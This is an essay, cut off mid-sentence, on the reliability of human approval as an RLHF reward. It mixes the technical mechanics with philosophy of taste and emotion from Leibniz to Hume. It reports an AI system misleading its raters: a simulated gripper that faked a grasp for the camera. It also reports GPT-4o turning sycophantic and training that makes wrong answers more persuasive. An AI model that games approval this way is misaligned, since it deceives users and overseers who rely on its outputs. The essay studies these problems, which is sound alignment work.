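# The reliability of human approval as a training signal

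## How human approval becomes a reward, and what it is meant to track

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce responses that score well on a prediction of what people would approve of. Developers use it for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as helpfulness, tact or clarity. A person compares two responses and picks one, a second model learns to predict such picks, and the system trains on the predictions. An approval is a person's favourable verdict on a response, whether given as a choice between two responses, a rating or a click on a thumbs-up button. The tracked quality is what that verdict should indicate, for example that an answer is correct or that it helps the user. People sometimes approve of a response that lacks the tracked quality, and training then pushes the system towards producing more responses like it.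 How much this matters depends largely on how often it happens and whether anyone would notice.

The method took its present form in 2017, in experiments that OpenAI and DeepMind ran together on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed a person two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in sequence, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. The researchers rated the backflip clips themselves, and they knew what they wanted and could see all of it in a short clip.

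The team also spent two hours writing a formula to specify the backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes the formula, which multiplies the robot's backward roll by a weighted sum of its height and a few other terms. It worked, though the team thought the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained from comparisons. The team judged elegance by eye rather than measuring it, so the claim that approval taught the better backflip also depends on human approval.

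Christiano and colleagues got harder evidence from eight robotics tasks and seven Atari games that already had a score. They hid the score from the learning system and trained it on human choices between short clips instead. Most of the choices came from contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. With 700 comparisons, the robots performed nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The team also tested a simulated rater that always picked the clip with the higher score. Human choices were typically between half as efficient and just as efficient as the simulated rater's. On one task they were more efficient, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. The games went less well, and on Qbert the system never beat the first level with human raters, possibly because such short clips are confusing to watch.

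A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its manipulator between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object. Raters mistook this for a grasp. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, but did not change the training method.

A failure in the game Pong had a different cause. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that when human feedback stopped early in training, the system settled into hitting the ball back and forth endlessly, neither winning nor losing a point. It had reached kinds of play that nobody had judged, and there the predicted approval was too high. With the gripper, the prediction of approval was accurate, but the raters were wrong about the grasp. Collecting more comparisons as training goes on can fix the Pong failure, but not the gripper failure if the raters keep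 looking through the same camera.

### From choices to a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the standard procedure for language models into three steps, with OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the classic example. A language model starts out as a program that continues text, so it may well reply to a question with more questions. In the first step, developers therefore train it further on examples of questions with good answers, about 10,000 in the classic recipe, until it answers in the expected form.

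In the next step people compare answers. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to the picks: a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. InstructGPT's reward model used some 33,000 prompts. The link between the number and the picks is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

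$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers one over the other is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, a two-point lead to 88%, and a three-point lead to 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other. Developers fit the reward model by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen over rejected})$ over all the pairs.

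Only the difference between two scores matters in this formula. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing, so a high score means that an answer is preferred to the others, not that it is good in any absolute sense. Raters' choices are relative too. Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be incorrect, since the rater has to pick the least bad answer even when all of them are wrong.

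Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because the formula alone implies, unrealistically, that raters almost never err when the gap is large. This caps the predicted probability at 95% and accounts for inattention, whose errors fall on both sides and average out over many comparisons. Errors that raters share, as with the gripper, do not average out, and the reward model learns them as preferences because nothing in the data distinguishes the two.

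The last step is reinforcement learning, that is, learning by trial and reward. The language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

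where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers have moved. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving: a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it free to pursue reward. So $\beta$ is one of the controls on optimisation pressure, the strength with which training pushes the system towards high-scoring answers. The penalty depends on the size of a move and not on its direction. A shift towards true answers costs as much as an equally large shift towards answers that merely please.

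Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation. This method uses the same verdicts, so any flaws in them still affect the trained model.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the mathematics of reward back to control engineering, where a reward is a fixed function. The same action in the same situation always gets the same number, and a higher number means better behaviour. RLHF takes on these assumptions when it treats human verdicts as a reward, and it also assumes that people have preferences over responses and that a number can measure them. But a person's preferences change with experience, and a reward model usually pools the choices of many people who may want different things.

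### Approval in the training of current systems

In 2022 human choices were the central source of reward for chat models. By 2025 three other sources were in use alongside them. The first is AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers, often guided by written principles. Anthropic introduced this under the name Constitutional AI and has continued to use it for its Claude models. The second is rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, against which a judging model scores each answer. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some of its items are nearly mechanical (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period), while others, such as engaging language, require the kind of judgement that a human rater would otherwise make. The third is automatically verifiable rewards, where a program checks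 the result, for instance by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

Price partly explains the shift from human to AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human data noisy but not very biased, and AI data more biased but less noisy. This difference is one of degree, since human raters also have biases, such as a preference for long answers.

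Developers disclose little about the mix of signals they use in training, but their disclosures show that it still includes human approval. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a statement of 29 April 2025, OpenAI said that it used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a longer account from OpenAI, describes a GPT-4o update that month that added those clicks as a further reward signal and turned out to flatter users. OpenAI also tests promising models on a small group of users before release and looks at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Approval thus served both as a reward in training and as part of the test of whether training had gone well, so an error common to both can go unnoticed.

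The 2026 documents are more general. In its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety and capability report that accompanies the release, OpenAI lists information from users and human trainers among its training data and says it uses reinforcement learning to teach its reasoning models to think before answering. This description doesn't show how large a role human approval plays. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could come from people, AI models or both.

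According to Lambert's survey of published recipes, DeepSeek trained R1, a 2025 reasoning model, mostly on problems with checkable answers during reinforcement learning, with a final round that combined such problems with reward models for general preferences. Nvidia has trained several of its Nemotron models on a mix of human comparisons and AI feedback. Several 2026 systems, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, began as about ten specialist models each, whose skills the developers then merged into one model. The balance of rewards may well vary between specialists. Lambert considers the exact proportion of human to AI preference data in the latest models unknown, and adds that companies widely regard their human data as a competitive advantage. The safest reading is that checkable rewards have taken over much of the training in mathematics and code, and that human or AI verdicts remain in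 use where no program can check the answer.

### Four questions about a verdict

What those verdicts should track depends on the request. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Unlike the question of who the president of the United States is, this one has no right answer independent of people's preferences. Most requests to a chatbot fall somewhere between the two, and people have to judge the reply's accuracy, tone and usefulness together with one click.

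Whether approval is reliable therefore depends on four questions: whether the same person, shown the same pair next week, would choose the same way; whether that choice tracks the intended quality; whether it still does after a system has trained on it; and whether anyone can tell. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The gripper's raters may have been perfectly consistent, but they were wrong. In the Atari games, anyone could check the raters' choices against the score, but there is no such score for advice about a difficult letter to a landlord.

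The false approval rate is the share of responses that raters approve among those lacking the quality approval is meant to track. The likelihood ratio is the approval rate among responses that have the quality, divided by the false approval rate. It measures how strongly an approval indicates that a response has the quality. At a ratio of 1, raters approve good and bad responses equally often, so their approval carries no information. The odds that an approved response has the quality are the odds before rating multiplied by the ratio.

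In a hypothetical example, a system gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive without making any of them right, and approval of wrong answers rises from 40% to 80%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Correct and approved | 54 | 54 |
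| Wrong and approved | 16 | 32 |
| All approvals | 70 | 86 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.25 | 1.125 |
| Chance that an approved answer is correct | 77% | 63% |

Before training, 60% of the system's answers were correct, as were 77% of the answers people approved. After training, 60% of all answers were still correct, but only 63% of approved ones were, so approval had become weak evidence of correctness. At the new false approval rate, 75% of all answers would have to be correct for 77% of approved answers to be correct again.

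The loss also shows up in comparisons. Suppose a rater sees one correct and one wrong answer and picks the one they approve of, choosing at random if they approve of both or neither. The rater picks the correct answer 75% of the time before training and 55% after. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model would score correct answers 1.1 points higher than wrong ones before training, but only 0.2 points higher after.

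To someone who sees only the approvals, the rise from 70 to 86 looks like progress. The same rise would occur if raters had stayed as discerning as before and the system now gave 92 correct answers. Telling that case apart from the one in the table requires an independent check, a way to find out whether an answer is correct without relying on the approvals.

Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have given different accounts of how far to trust such a verdict. Four views recur, some of them compatible. The first is that a feeling can be a good sign of a quality even when nobody can state which features give a thing that quality, much as a person can see that a backflip is clumsy without knowing why. The second is that approval, perhaps under suitable conditions, is what makes a response good, so there is no further quality for approval to miss. The third, more sceptical view is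 that only an independent check can show a signal to be accurate, and that raters' confidence and agreement cannot. The fourth is that a signal may be accurate while nothing is optimised to produce it, but lose that accuracy once a system is trained to do so.

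## The view that a feeling can be a trustworthy sign of a quality whose ground is unknown

Skilled painters can tell good work from bad, but when asked what is wrong with a bad picture, they often say only that it lacks a certain something. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz counted this ability as knowledge. In his view, the painters respond to the features that make a picture good (the ground of its quality) without being able to name them, and their displeasure is a sign that those features are missing. If Leibniz was right, a rater who can't explain why they preferred one of two answers may still have judged well.

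### Clear but confused knowledge

Leibniz, in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684), sorted knowledge by what it enables a person to do. Knowledge of a thing is clear if it lets the person recognise the thing again, and obscure if it doesn't, like the memory of a flower glimpsed once. Clear knowledge is distinct when the person can list the marks that set the thing apart from others, and confused when the thing has such marks but the person can't list them. "Confused" here means unanalysed, so a confused judgement can still be accurate. An assayer, who tests metals, has distinct knowledge of gold because he can list its weight, its colour and how it behaves in acid. Knowledge of colours, smells and tastes is clear but confused, and so is a painter's knowledge of good painting.

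Leibniz wrote that nobody can explain red to a blind man. To teach someone what red is, one has to show them something red or remind them of something red they have seen. Teaching someone what tact is in a chatbot's reply seems to require examples in much the same way.

A rubric is closer to the list of marks an assayer uses to identify gold, but using such a list still requires what Leibniz called confused knowledge, which is the ability to recognise something without being able to list the marks that distinguish it. The assayer recognises heaviness and yellowness in this way. Leibniz doubted that people have any knowledge they have analysed completely, though he thought their knowledge of numbers comes close. Likewise, a rubric that asks for engaging language doesn't list the marks of such language. Anyone who rejects verdicts because the judge can't fully explain them would have to reject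 most rubrics too.

The painters' "I know not what" was a fashionable phrase. Cubells Bartolomé (2017), in *La irreductible percepció sensible i l'apreciació de la bellesa artística en Leibniz*, traces its spread to the Jesuit writer Dominique Bouhours, and notes that critics of classicism used it for what is peculiar to the experience of art. René Descartes had told a correspondent in 1630 that one could simply call whatever pleases most people the most beautiful, though he admitted that this was not well defined. Leibniz instead treated the unexplained judgement as a kind of knowledge, which differs only in degree from that of someone who can give reasons. But he offered no evidence that painters judge accurately, whereas in David Hume's later story of two wine-tasters, emptying the barrel confirms their judgement. The painters' agreement is not such evidence, because painters who merely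 shared a fashion would agree just as readily and be just as unable to explain why.

Another puzzle is how a feeling can carry information about something it doesn't resemble. Red looks nothing like the tiny motions that, according to Leibniz, cause people to see it. He answered that relations among sensations correspond to relations among their causes. Similarly, a circle projected onto a tilted surface becomes an ellipse, which has a different shape but follows from the circle by a rule. Ott (2016), in *Leibniz on Sensation and the Limits of Reason*, objects that this can't explain why people see red rather than some other colour, since any set of sensations with the same relations would serve equally well. This is a serious problem for Leibniz, who held that everything has an explanation, but it doesn't prevent feelings from serving as signs. A rater's liking for an answer can indicate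 accuracy without resembling it, as long as the rater tends to prefer the more accurate answer.

In *On Wisdom*, an essay from around 1690, Leibniz extended the idea from recognising things to liking them. He wrote that pleasure is the feeling of a perfection or excellence, in oneself or in something else. People often can't say what is excellent about a thing they like, but those who look for the cause usually find one. In music, for example, a sounding string produces a series of invisible pulses, and when these follow an order, listeners enjoy the order without perceiving it as order. Rhyme and drumbeats please for the same reason, but their order is easier to notice.

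Leibniz acknowledged that such feelings can mislead. People sometimes like what lacks the quality, as when a tasty meal is unhealthy. They also dislike some real excellences, such as an enemy's courage or the virtue of someone who outshines them, because the thought of how the other person's merit will harm them spoils the pleasure. He believed that nature had made some things sweet to draw people and animals to what they need, but that misuse and excess could make this attraction harmful. He therefore wanted reason to govern the pleasures of the senses.

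Scholars disagree about whether Leibniz thought that pleasure is a perception of perfection or a feeling caused by that perception. Parvizian, in *Leibniz on Intellectual Pleasure, Perception of Perfection, and Power*, argues that he held both, at least for the pleasures that come from knowledge. Learning of some perfection in the universe or in God causes the pleasure, and the pleasure is itself a perception of an increase in the person's own power. If something similar happens when people read a chatbot's answer, their pleasure is most directly a sign that they feel more capable than before. They often feel that way because the answer taught them something, but a wrong answer that they believed could plausibly have the same effect.

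### Thirst, roses and virtue

In the last of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), Descartes argued that the purpose of sensations is to indicate what is good or bad for the combination of mind and body. Pain in a foot makes a person protect it, and thirst makes them drink. He thought sensations were a poor guide to the nature of things, since nothing in a fire need resemble the feeling of heat. But a person can sensibly drink when thirsty without knowing why bodies need water.

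In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that a sensation can be a natural sign of a quality whose nature is unknown. Someone who smells a rose knows the sensation well, but knows the quality in the rose only as whatever causes it. Reid also distinguished instinctive judgements of beauty, which people make at once without being able to name any excellence that would justify them, from rational judgements, which rest on an excellence the person can specify. The same piece of workmanship may please a child who has no idea why and an expert who sees how each part suits its purpose. On this view, the expert's reasons can confirm the child's liking or show that the child was charmed by a bad piece of work.

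Francis Hutcheson had applied a similar idea to morals in his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). He provisionally described moral goodness as a quality in actions that leads people who gain nothing from the action to approve of it and love the person who does it. He identified the quality by people's response to it before looking for its ground, which he took to be benevolence.

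Hutcheson's restriction to approval from people who gain nothing matters for RLHF. If a chatbot praises someone's business plan, a contractor with no stake in the plan may meet his condition when rating the reply, but the plan's author does not meet it when clicking thumbs-up.

### Feelings about one's own thinking

Leibniz, Reid and Hutcheson mostly argued from familiar examples. Psychologists have since studied feelings about one's own thinking, which are easier to check. For example, someone who can't recall a name may feel strongly that they know it. Proust, in *The Representational Structure of Feelings* (2015), cites research by Koriat and Levy-Sadot showing that a strong feeling of knowing reliably predicts that the person will eventually retrieve the name. The feeling is reliable even though the person doesn't understand how memory works. These findings are better evidence than Leibniz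 had about his painters, because the later recall shows whether the feeling was right.

Proust, a philosopher, also describes a modern counterpart of the painters. Experienced carpenters and musicians feel that a sequence of actions, their own or someone else's, looks or sounds right before they can identify why. In her account, the brain compares what is happening with what it expects, and the feeling reflects the size of the gap. The comparison is fast because it combines many cues at once, automatically and without the person forming any particular belief.

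On this account, a feeling of rightness can only be as reliable as the expectations behind it. A carpenter who has cut a thousand joints has accurate expectations about joints. A rater comparing two draft contracts, who has never written a contract or seen one fail, has little to judge them by except how other documents read, but may feel just as sure as the carpenter.

Proust calls a feeling about a mental task integral when it carries information about how the task will turn out, and incidental when it rests on cues unrelated to the outcome. Correcting a person doesn't necessarily remove a misplaced feeling. Two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after someone measures them and finds them equal, and anger lingers after its cause turns out to be a misunderstanding. Proust argues that beliefs can take control of what a person does but can't entirely suppress the feeling. If she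 is right, telling raters that longer answers aren't better may change their choices even though they still feel drawn to the longer answer.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for trusting unexplained approvals runs as follows.

1. A feeling is a sign of a quality if people have the feeling more often when the quality is present than when it is absent.
2. This requires a dependable link between the ground of the quality and the feeling. It doesn't require anyone to know what the ground is.
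3. People have such links for some qualities, as the research on feelings of knowing shows.
4. So a feeling can be good evidence of a quality whose ground nobody can state.
5. A rater's choice between two answers often expresses such a feeling, so the choice can be good evidence too.

Step 1 amounts to a likelihood ratio above 1. Step 2 seems correct, though people who want reasons for every verdict would disagree. A baby's crying is good evidence of hunger or discomfort even though the baby knows nothing about nutrition. The weak point is the move to step 5, which is only the claim that the choice *can* be good evidence. A link between feeling and quality in one area, such as memory, is no evidence of a link in another, such as judging medical advice. The argument refutes the complaint that raters' verdicts are worthless because raters can't explain them, but it doesn't establish which raters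 judge well or on what subjects. The robot's backflip was an easy case because nothing about it was hidden from the raters.

### When thirst is a false sign

Descartes himself gave a hard case. A person with dropsy, an illness in which fluid builds up in the body, may feel very thirsty even though drinking will make the illness worse. The thirst is misleading every time, for as long as the illness lasts, and the patient can't tell it from ordinary thirst.

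Descartes replied that the mind receives only the last stage of a process in the nerves, and that different causes can produce the same last stage. A dry throat usually means that the body needs water. It is therefore best for a dry throat to produce thirst, even though this misleads people with dropsy, because the alternative would mislead healthy people, who are far more common.

This defends thirst as a general policy, so its success depends on how many thirsty people have dropsy. Suppose drinking harms every thirsty person who has dropsy and helps every other thirsty person. In a town where 1 in 100 thirsty people has dropsy, thirst correctly signals that drinking will help 99% of the time. On a hospital ward where 80 in 100 thirsty patients have dropsy, it is correct only 20% of the time, though thirst works the same way there and is just as convincing. Asking more patients on the ward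 wouldn't help, just as extra raters wouldn't have helped with the robot gripper.

Evidence from another source does help. Descartes recommended checking one sense against others, and using memory and an understanding of causes. A doctor who sees swollen legs can tell that the patient's thirst is misleading. Feelings can therefore still serve as signs despite the dropsy case, but a single figure for their accuracy is nearly useless, because raters who are right about 90% of ordinary questions could be wrong about almost all questions of a particular kind, and the average would not reveal this.

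### Feelings that natural selection shaped

Descartes could trust thirst in general because he believed that a good God had designed it. Evolution by natural selection explains the origin of human feelings differently, and some philosophers use evolutionary debunking arguments to claim that this explanation undermines trust in feelings, at least where values are concerned.

Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (2024) illustrates debunking arguments with a case inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers argue similarly that natural selection shaped people's values without tracking moral truth, so people have no good reason to think their values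 are correct. Sharon Street argues that there is no reason to suppose that knowing moral truths helped anyone's ancestors to reproduce, so people's values are extremely unlikely to match those truths. Joyce argues that the capacity for moral judgement evolved because it fostered cooperation, and that this explains people's values without any need for moral truths.

The objection has no force against thirst, because animals whose thirst matches their need for water survive better, so selection favours an accurate sign. Selection probably also favours accurately noticing that someone is angry or that a companion is incompetent. It is much less obvious that survival depended on knowing whether a criminal deserves to suffer or how much an animal's pain matters. Many of the feelings that raters rely on also come more from practice than from evolution. An editor's sense that a sentence is unclear,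 for example, comes largely from years of watching readers misunderstand sentences. The objection is therefore strongest against approvals that express moral judgements and weak against approvals of clear prose.

Some debunking arguments target all moral values at once. Dale and Saad consider these arguably the least plausible, because it can be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up a large part of what one believes. Other debunking arguments target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for one's own species. These look more troublesome for RLHF. If raters share a bias towards their own group because such a bias helped their ancestors, they will approve of answers that express it, and their agreement will not be evidence that the answers are fair.

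Dale and Saad stress that philosophers dispute debunking arguments as a whole, and that even a successful one lowers confidence in a value without proving it false. Ordinary adults have had plenty of feedback from other people and still have no particular skill at assessing these arguments. Dale and Saad conclude that it would be foolhardy to rest a high-stakes decision on their reaction to one, and that such feedback is unlikely to teach the skill to an AI system either. They suggest that developers would do better to use human feedback to train a system to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. This still relies on approval, but the overseer judges a particular action before it happens and can stop it.

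Street herself responds by denying that moral truths are independent of people's attitudes. If attitudes determine what is right, a different evolutionary history would have produced different attitudes and, with them, different moral truths, so the two would still match. But approval would then no longer be a sign of something beyond itself.

### Evidence, or a reason to look for evidence

In *Emotional Insight* (2013), the philosopher Michael Brady argues that an emotion stands in for reasons the person has yet to find. It is valuable because it keeps their attention on what provoked it, so that they look for features that would justify the emotion or show it to be misplaced. On his view, a rater's liking for an answer is a good reason to examine the answer further, but no reason to believe that it is good.

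In *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, Mitchell (2017) responds to two of Brady's arguments against treating emotions as evidence. One of them compares emotion with sight. It would be odd to ask someone looking at an oak why they see it as a tree, unless one wanted to know about eyes and brains. But Brady claims that it always makes sense to ask why someone is afraid of a dog or in awe of a painting. He concludes that an emotion needs reasons behind it and can't settle a question as sight can.

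Mitchell replies that asking why someone feels an emotion doesn't always make sense. People at a funeral don't ask the bereaved why they are sad about the death. He grants that the question is usually in order, because emotions can go wrong in many ways. Fear is about danger to oneself, so someone frightened of an animal may misjudge either the animal or its power to hurt them. A house spider is dangerous to flies but not normally to people. Emotions also include a feeling of approval or disapproval, which is a response to the object and not one of its features, and this adds another source of error. Mitchell concludes that good cases exist for emotions but are rarer than for sight.

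The funeral example is less convincing for approval than for grief. Mitchell considers the objection that people accept the mourner's sadness because they already know that such a death is a loss, so the sadness justifies nothing. He answers that the sadness expresses a more personal fact, that this death is a loss for this mourner, and that one can hardly separate the loss from the feeling. That may be true of grief, but whether an answer about drug doses is correct does not depend on how anyone feels about it.

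His account of why emotions go wrong is more useful here. If self-concern adds ways to err, people should judge answers about themselves, their work or their plans less accurately than answers about subjects that don't affect them. Hutcheson's condition that the approver gain nothing would then be a sensible precaution.

Brady also argues that an emotion can't be evidence of its own appropriateness. According to a widely held theory of value words, calling a dog dangerous partly means that fear of it is appropriate. So if fear were evidence that the dog is dangerous, it would also be evidence that the fear itself is appropriate, which looks circular. RLHF would have the same problem if "helpful" simply meant "deserving of approval".

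Mitchell answers that someone who is afraid of a dog doesn't infer the danger from their fear. The dog appears dangerous to them, in the way a table appears rectangular, and the fear feels like a fitting response to a danger that exists whether or not they are afraid. The appearance may be false, but relying on it until there is reason for doubt is no more circular than relying on one's eyes. He contrasts this with a phobia of spiders in which the revulsion makes no sense even to the person who feels it. But the reply depends on a further feeling, the sense that one's response is fitting, and a person can also have that feeling about a harmless dog.

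Even if this defence succeeds, it covers only the rater. Raters have the answer in front of them, and it strikes them as good. The developer typically learns only that they chose it, and Mitchell admits that a bare fact of this kind is a poor description of the evidence an emotion provides. For the developer, a rater's choice is like another person's fear of a dog. The fear is strong evidence of danger if that person is seldom afraid of harmless dogs, but weak evidence if they fear every dog. This reasoning isn't circular, but it requires the developer to know something about the rater's record.

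Brady and Mitchell disagree less about what to do next. Mitchell points out that art critics often show people which features make a painting beautiful after those people have already seen that it is beautiful. This is the kind of search for reasons that Brady recommends, and it can succeed only if the first impression was a response to something in the painting. In a typical comparison task, however, the rater's first impression can go into the training data without any such search.

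### Where the link was formed

A feeling, then, is a trustworthy sign of a quality only if the link between them formed in conditions like those in which people now rely on it. The feeling that someone knows what they are talking about may not meet this condition when people use it to judge chatbots. People acquire it mainly by listening to other people, who can seldom talk fluently and in detail about a subject they know nothing about. A language model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. If the feeling depends on fluency, a person who judges other people well may judge chatbots badly.

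Other feelings should transfer better. A rater learns what sounds rude among people who take offence at much the same things as a landlord would, so when the rater feels that a letter to a landlord is rude, it hardly matters whether a person or a machine wrote it. The rater's sense that the letter states the tenant's legal rights correctly is less trustworthy, unless the rater has dealt with such disputes and learned how they turned out.

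## The view that approval makes a response good

A rater who thinks a letter states a tenant's rights correctly can be wrong, because the law doesn't depend on what the rater thinks. It is harder to say how a rater who laughs at a joke in a chatbot's reply could be mistaken. Perhaps the joke is funny just because people laugh at it. If every quality that developers want in a response were like this, approval would make a response good, and the false approval rate would be zero by definition. In the example of the system whose approvals rose from 70 to 86 in every 100 answers, the rise would be a real improvement, however the system achieved it.

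### The question in Plato's *Euthyphro*

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, the title character is prosecuting his father for murder and is confident that doing so is pious. When Socrates asks him what piety is, Euthyphro answers that the pious is what the gods love. Because one god may love what another hates, they revise this to what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it (10a).

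Socrates' own argument, summarised in the introduction to Project Gutenberg's *Euthyphro*, starts from ordinary cases. A thing is a carried thing because someone carries it, not the other way round. In the same way, a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. But Euthyphro agrees that the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious. If "pious" and "dear to the gods" meant the same, we could swap the terms, and it would follow that the gods love pious acts because they love them. So piety must be something else, which the gods recognise. Euthyphro could have avoided this conclusion by denying that the gods have any reason for what they love, but their love would then be arbitrary.

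The gods' love either detects that an act is pious, as a thermometer detects a fever, or makes it pious, as votes make a candidate the winner. In both cases, the gods love all the pious acts and no others. Similarly, even if raters approved of all the good responses and no others, the match wouldn't show whether they had recognised the goodness or created it. The difference matters when approval changes, because if approval makes responses good, a change in what raters like changes which responses are good, whereas if raters detect quality, their approvals become less accurate when they grow careless.

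### Hume's true judges

Most people believe both that there is no point in arguing about taste and that some tastes are absurd, and these opinions are hard to reconcile. The reasoning behind the first is that a belief can be false because it refers to something beyond itself, which a feeling does not, so a thousand people can feel differently about a poem without any of them being wrong. David Hume illustrated the second in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where he remarked that anyone who considered the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

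Hume tried to keep what was right in both. He accepted that beauty belongs to the feeling and is not a quality in things, but he thought that some qualities in things are naturally suited to produce that feeling and that some people respond to them better than others. People don't trust a man with a fever to judge flavours, and they take the colour a healthy eye sees in daylight to be an object's true colour, even if they think colour exists only in perception. Hume thought the rules of good writing were just generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. If readers enjoyed the poet Ariosto because of his supposed faults, those wouldn't be faults, and critics would have to change the rules.

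To explain what makes one response better than another, Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen tasted wine from a cask with an excellent reputation. One called it good apart from a slight taste of leather. The other also liked it, but noticed a taste of iron. Everyone laughed at them until somebody emptied the cask and found an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

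Hume used the word "delicacy" for this ability to notice every ingredient in a mixture, however faint. He thought the kinsmen would have had it even if nobody had emptied the cask, though they would have found it harder to convince the others. In criticism, he thought established principles could serve as proof, as the key did for the kinsmen. If a critic can't see a blemish in one poem but admits that the same kind of blemish spoils another, where it is more obvious, he must conclude that his own perception was at fault.

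However, the key confirms only that the kinsmen tasted leather and iron, not that leather makes wine worse. Someone who enjoyed the hint of leather would have been just as right about what was in the cask. The story is therefore good evidence that some people perceive more than others, but it doesn't settle whose liking should count.

Hume held that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who are rare. They have strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. A critic without delicacy notices only the most obvious features of a work, and one without practice hesitates and gets confused. Hume thought that even an experienced critic should read an important work more than once, because a first reading is hurried and showy beauty pleases at first but soon palls. People who have never compared better and worse works admire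 trifles. Prejudice, such as friendship with the author or hostility to a foreign custom, distorts a critic's response. Judges also need good sense to see whether the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose, which is to persuade in a speech and to instruct in a history.

Hume saw that this raises the question of how to find such people. The theory would be circular if good judges were simply those who like good poems, and good poems those that good judges like. He replied that whether a person has the marks of a good judge is a question of fact, which people can dispute with evidence like any other. This works well for practice and comparison, since one can find out how many sonnets a critic has read without deciding which sonnets are good. It works less well for delicacy, which he preferred to check by seeing how the critic responds to models that many nations and ages have admired.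 That check presupposes their admiration, so the standard rests partly on lasting approval, such as that for Homer.

Some disagreements remain, and Hume considered them blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and one person may like concise prose while another likes it ornate. There is no standard for deciding between these preferences. A reward model trained on many raters' pooled choices will still assign one score to concise replies and another to ornate ones.

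Contractors who read two replies once, on a subject they don't know, lack at least the practice that Hume requires of a good judge. His theory therefore gives little support to treating their average verdict as the standard, even though it makes beauty depend entirely on feeling.

### Wright's test

Twentieth-century philosophers made Hume's idea more precise. In 1989, Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts tied to concepts of people's responses in specified conditions. Yates argues in *Response-Dependence* (2008) that the idea is about properties rather than concepts. On such an account, being red means having some feature that causes normal people to have a certain kind of experience in normal light. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red if someone opened the door.

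In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) extended this to value in general, defining values as exactly those things that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This definition depends on what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Lewis took valuing something to be wanting to want it. An addict who hates craving a drug wants the drug but doesn't value it, and a user who is ashamed of enjoying a chatbot's flattery seems to be in a similar position when clicking thumbs-up. For Lewis, conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. He conceded that his theory comes uncomfortably close to implying that other things would have been values if people had been differently disposed.

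Crispin Wright looked for a way to tell which qualities depend on judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities*, his test starts from a statement of this form:

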